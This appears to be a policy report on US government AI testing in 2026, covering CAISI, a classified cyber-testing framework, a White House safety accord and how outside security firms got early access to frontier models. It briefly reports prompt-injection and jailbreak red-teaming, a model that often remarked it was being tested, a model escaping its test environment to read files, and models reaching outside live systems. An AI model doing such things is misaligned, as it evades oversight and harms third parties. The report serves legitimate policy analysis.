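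His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no public reason, though an official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

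On 9 June, between these two departures, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The article, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its main points.

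Withholding some results can be reasonable. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and a developer might share less if it expected CAISI to publish its model's weaknesses. But in 2024 CAISI's predecessor published success rates while giving the attacks only vague labels.

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd supported a large role for the National Security Agency (NSA) in protecting infrastructure and wanted it to work with CAISI.

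CAISI's work was still being published after the June instruction. On 17 July NIST released a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but CAISI warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

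A security firm could have tested this model itself, as it could the DeepSeek models. A public report on an unreleased American model would have given it much more information that it could not get on its own.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had cancelled the signing of a very similar draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

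The order set up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop classified tests of those abilities and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may submit a model that is still in development, and the NSA's director decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose some of these partners together.

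The order only required consultation with NIST, which had run the government's main programme for testing frontier models since 2024. According to people who spoke to the Journal, some officials believed that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that earlier drafts had allowed the government 90 days. Sacks welcomed the change because developers could now comply without delaying releases. He also said the process should apply only to models with a large jump in cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. If officials follow that reading, most new models will not go through the process.

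The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished on time, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics and the date when companies would begin using the framework were also secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

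Agencies have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on them. But this doesn't justify hiding how a company becomes a trusted partner. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order itself contains no criteria for choosing partners, so a security firm cannot tell whether it is eligible or whom to ask.

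*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a report by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and judges whether a model has reached it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would provide a second opinion, but the work would go to large, established institutions instead of small security firms.

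The government also showed in June that it could restrict access to a model already on the market. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the Fable 5 restriction as a ban on use by foreigners. A foreign security firm could therefore lose the ordinary paid access it needs to test its customers' products, even if it belonged to the consortium.

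### CAISI's ties to the White House

In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with much the same duties. President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. At about the same time, leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included outside audits.

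*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

Some critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy.

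Supporters of closer ties to the White House say that a direct line could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in July the administration left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, even though the Commerce Department was taking part. CAISI might also have a better chance of persuading developers to fix the problems it finds if the White House listened to it.

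The critics have the stronger argument on independence. Officials had reportedly already removed a director because of his former employer and told CAISI to stop publishing, and an informal reporting line leaves even fewer records for Congress or the public to examine. More money would improve the tests but would not solve that problem. The Associated Press did not report a case of anyone altering a finding, so the worst fear remains unproven.

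### A small firm's options by the end of 2026

The imaginary ten-person firm that measures how well models can hack might still want to test a developer's next model before release. In the relaunched consortium, it could ask to join BENGAL or help draft a testing standard. Either might improve its software and introduce it to useful people, but it would still need a private agreement with the developer to get the model.

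The firm could also approach CAISI directly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers among the unit's duties. CAISI may well want to use the firm's simulated network, especially now that it tests models from five developers. The firm could supply the network without access to the models, as Gray Swan apparently did with its benchmark when the British institute used it in 2024. Gray Swan benefited because the two institutes published the results. If CAISI does not publish its results, the firm may have nothing to show its customers.

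Some government testing work is open to contractors, but it may not suit this firm. In March, CDO Magazine (2026) reported that NIST was looking for companies to host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. NIST wanted new models hosted quickly and with high uptime, which a cloud provider can offer more easily than a small team of hackers. NIST's notice was only a market survey and did not commit it to hiring anyone.

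The executive order may bring the firm funding before it brings access to models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says that the order steers federal grants towards companies building AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The firm's software measures what a model can attack, so the firm would probably have to adapt it to find flaws that a customer can repair. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. A firm could find customers among the community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities that the clearinghouse is meant to help.

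Becoming a trusted partner would be far more valuable than the other routes, because only it explicitly includes early access to a frontier model. It is mainly meant to protect critical infrastructure, so a firm that defends power companies may have a better claim than one that only sells benchmarks. Developers will probably favour companies they already know. The government also helps choose the partners, which adds a political risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration.

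The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each partner performs. The founder of the ten-person firm could then find out whether to apply, although the criteria would not guarantee the firm a place.

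## 2023 to 2026: how outside firms that tested unreleased models got access

Outside organisations were testing unreleased frontier models before the consortium existed. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and NIST began recruiting consortium members that November. If membership later helped security firms get access to such models, some firms should have gained access after joining, and members should have gained it more often than similar firms that did not join.

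Seven of the ten organisations in the table were on the founding list that NIST published in February 2024. NIST has published no list of members who joined after the relaunch, so a "no" in the third column does not rule out later membership. The tests are documented examples and are not always the organisation's first.

| Organisation | Legal form | On the February 2024 list | Documented pre-release test | Route | Kind of access |
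|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (formerly ARC Evals) | Nonprofit | Yes | GPT-4, before March 2023 | Agreement with the developer | Early versions of the model |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit in 2024 | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Agreement with the developer | Near-final version with its reasoning visible |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Agreement with the developer | Several versions, one of them helpful-only for biology |
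| Accenture | Company (consultancy) | Yes | No model named | Agreement with the developer | Employee-like access at Anthropic |
| Cranium AI | Company | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| Preamble | Company | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| Robust Intelligence | Company, bought by Cisco | Yes | None known | Purchase | Possibly through Cisco |
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Company | No | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Agreement with the developer | Model run on Irregular's own hacking tests |
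| Gray Swan | Company | No | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Competition material, used with the developer | Version with safeguards on |
| Haize Labs | Company | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Contracts with developers

Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the best recent example of a security firm getting access to an unreleased model. Irregular measures how well models can attack real systems, as does the hypothetical ten-person firm.

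Irregular used its own tests. In the largest, FrontierCyber, the model must reach a verifiable goal on real, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw and no known way in. OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra before launch, and Irregular ran it in sealed environments without public internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges but none of the seven in the hardest category, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 overall.

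Both companies then published the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the scores down by difficulty and describes some of the flaws the model found, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular left out the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems people use.

Neither company published the contract, the price or the length of the test. Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it could carry out. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI refused anything Irregular asked for, though the thanks may well be deserved.

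Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for test conditions. It says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five. SecureBio narrowed its plans and ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Apollo had three days to test Astra, with high-volume access for two of them. It looked for deception and sabotage, and found that Astra's reasoning often included remarks that the model was probably being tested. At one high reasoning setting, these remarks appeared in 41.1% of samples. Because of them and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of bad behaviour substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

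OpenAI also used four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks. They had grey-box access through a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, whereas ordinary customers see only the refusal. None of the four found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI said it had longstanding relationships with them but did not name them, so they could include Preamble, Haize Labs or any other firm in the table.

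A paid account would have been a poor substitute for this kind of access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully measure the public version of Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and sent others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Even with an agreement with the developer, testers may not get to test the version customers will use. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5, the UK institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the safeguards.

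In September 2026 Anthropic tried a much closer arrangement with Accenture, whose evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. This could remove the worst time limits, because an embedded team would not have to wait for a finished model. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

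### Red-teaming competitions

Gray Swan got some of its tests from people who entered its public competitions, called arenas. It has also worked with the US and UK institutes on this kind of testing. In its indirect prompt injection arena, attackers use hidden instructions to try to make an AI agent steal data or spend money without permission.

Gray Swan then turns the entries into a benchmark. For Astra, it used 1,810 selected attacks from arenas held from January to April 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It ran them on a version of Astra with the safeguards on and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

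The entrants wrote these attacks months before Astra's release, so they probably never tested Astra itself. They may have attacked other unreleased models, since OpenAI does not say which models the arenas targeted. Early access to Astra went to the company that organised the competition and owned the attack collection.

A ten-person firm could still gain practice by entering, and perhaps a reputation among the people who hire red-teamers, without first joining the consortium. To get access to the next unreleased model, it would do better to build a test that developers want to use. Gray Swan had already done this in 2024, when the British institute used AgentHarm on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

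### Purchase by a larger company

A small firm can also sell itself to a company that developers already trust. Cisco, another founding member of the consortium, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. Once a small firm's engineers work for the buyer, the buyer's agreements with developers can cover them without a new contract.

In April 2026 Anthropic named Cisco as one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, which Tom's Hardware describes as an early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Former Robust Intelligence staff at Cisco may have used the model through the programme. If so, they were working for a large company that was looking for flaws in software, not judging whether the model was safe to release.

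The sale came only six months after the consortium's launch, when some members were still waiting for assignments. The two companies could have met through NIST, but a large security vendor looking for an AI security start-up probably would not have needed an introduction.

### Membership and the dates

The table is good evidence that a firm did not need to be on the founding list to get access, since Irregular and Gray Swan were not on it and both tested Astra before release. It is weaker evidence that membership was not enough. Membership brought Cranium AI and Preamble no publicly known access, but they may have done confidential work.

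The kind of organisation seems to have mattered more than consortium membership. METR, Apollo and SecureBio were all members and all got access to unreleased models, but each studies dangers that developers promise to assess before release. OpenAI needed a biology evaluator for Astra, and few organisations could do the job. By contrast, a bank is a more natural customer than OpenAI for a firm like Cranium.

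METR's access began before the consortium did, so it cannot have come from membership. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, after joining the consortium, and might have gained access by meeting OpenAI's staff in a working group. But Apollo had probably finished testing before the consortium's members first met in person, because OpenAI released o1 that same week. Apollo also specialises in deception by AI systems, which OpenAI had its own reasons to investigate.

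The tests of Astra are even harder to credit to the consortium. They took place by early September 2026, after a long period without known meetings, and NIST had not expected activities to resume until August. Two of the evaluators OpenAI named had been founding members and two had not. If membership had been an important qualification, OpenAI could easily have chosen more members.

Access may also have led to membership, since organisations that already tested frontier models had an obvious reason to join a group on testing methods. FAR AI said when it joined that it was already red-teaming such models. A simple count of members with access would therefore overstate NIST's role, because some members already had their contacts when they joined.

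No firm is publicly known to have met a developer's staff in a working group and then tested that developer's next model. This may have happened without being reported, because developers often don't name their testers. For example, Anthropic reported that an outside partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 escape the limits of its test environment to read files, but it did not name the partner.

Published cases also leave out the failures, since system cards omit firms that rejected a developer's terms or never heard back. This makes direct contracts look easier to get than they are. Irregular got one with OpenAI, but many other firms may have written to the company and received no reply.

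### Why developers use few testers

Developers have good security reasons to be selective about who tests their models. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations, which it blamed on a misconfigured test environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the test systems were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. If an experienced specialist like Irregular can be involved in such a mistake, developers have reason to worry about testers they hardly know.

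The results can be dangerous too. During Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in databases, browsers and phones. Until the makers fix them, everyone who has seen the results knows a way into other people's systems. With 20 testers instead of one, many more people would have to keep the flaws secret.

Information about the safeguards also needs protection. OpenAI's feedback to its four red-teaming organisations helped them find weak points much more systematically, and the same information would help a criminal do so too. OpenAI had meanwhile encrypted Astra's saved versions and tightened internal access to them, but every account given to an outside firm is an exception to controls like these.

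Repeat testers are also more efficient because they know the developer's policies and can improve their attacks from one model to the next. But when developers reuse the same testers, those testers may keep missing the same things, and new firms cannot get the experience they need to qualify for the work.

These are good reasons to vet testers and supervise them closely, but not to give a vetted evaluator only four days. The short access period has more to do with release schedules. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expected this to get worse.

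### Can an evaluator be independent?

Developers decide who tests their models, so evaluators depend on their goodwill. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. A firm that charges for its work has an even stronger incentive, because it could lose a customer over an unwelcome report.

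Personal ties add to the problem. After METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face, critics pointed out that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

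Such ties would be hard to avoid completely. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate given to NPR, and most people with the right skills have worked with the developers or know someone who has. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. This could give private security firms an opportunity, since they mostly lack such ties, though they would form their own as soon as developers started paying them.

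Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wants the law to require outside evaluations and set out how extensive they must be. That would give evaluators a stronger bargaining position, because a firm that insists on 20 days for an evaluation can now lose the job to one that accepts four.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

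Each company promised to watch its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check these controls, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The outsider is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

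Under the accord, the company chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The clause on auditors also sets no minimum period and does not guarantee access to an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or model internals. An auditor would presumably need to see security records and talk to staff, but the company can decide how much to show.

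At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor may therefore start a month before the standards the company is supposed to meet are settled. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

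The strongest objection is that developers can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press reported. If a company refuses to give an auditor the records of a break-in, the auditor can complain to the board committee, but the accord names no regulator that could order the company to hand them over. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and CAISI has no permanent director and publishes little.

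Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under professional standards and can lose their licence for a bad audit. The accord has no equivalent. Its signatories promised only to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices together, so the companies under audit will have a large part in deciding what a good audit is. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

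Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment company Schellman, also criticised the arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" in a piece whose headline described a "giant loophole" in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if developers had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still fair, because any firm can currently call itself an AI auditor.

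The accord could bring security firms work that NIST's consortium never offered. A firm can check access controls, monitoring and incident response without needing a new way to jailbreak a model. But the companies must hire within 28 days of announcing the dates, which leaves a ten-person start-up very little time to introduce itself. They will probably turn to firms whose contracts their lawyers have already approved.
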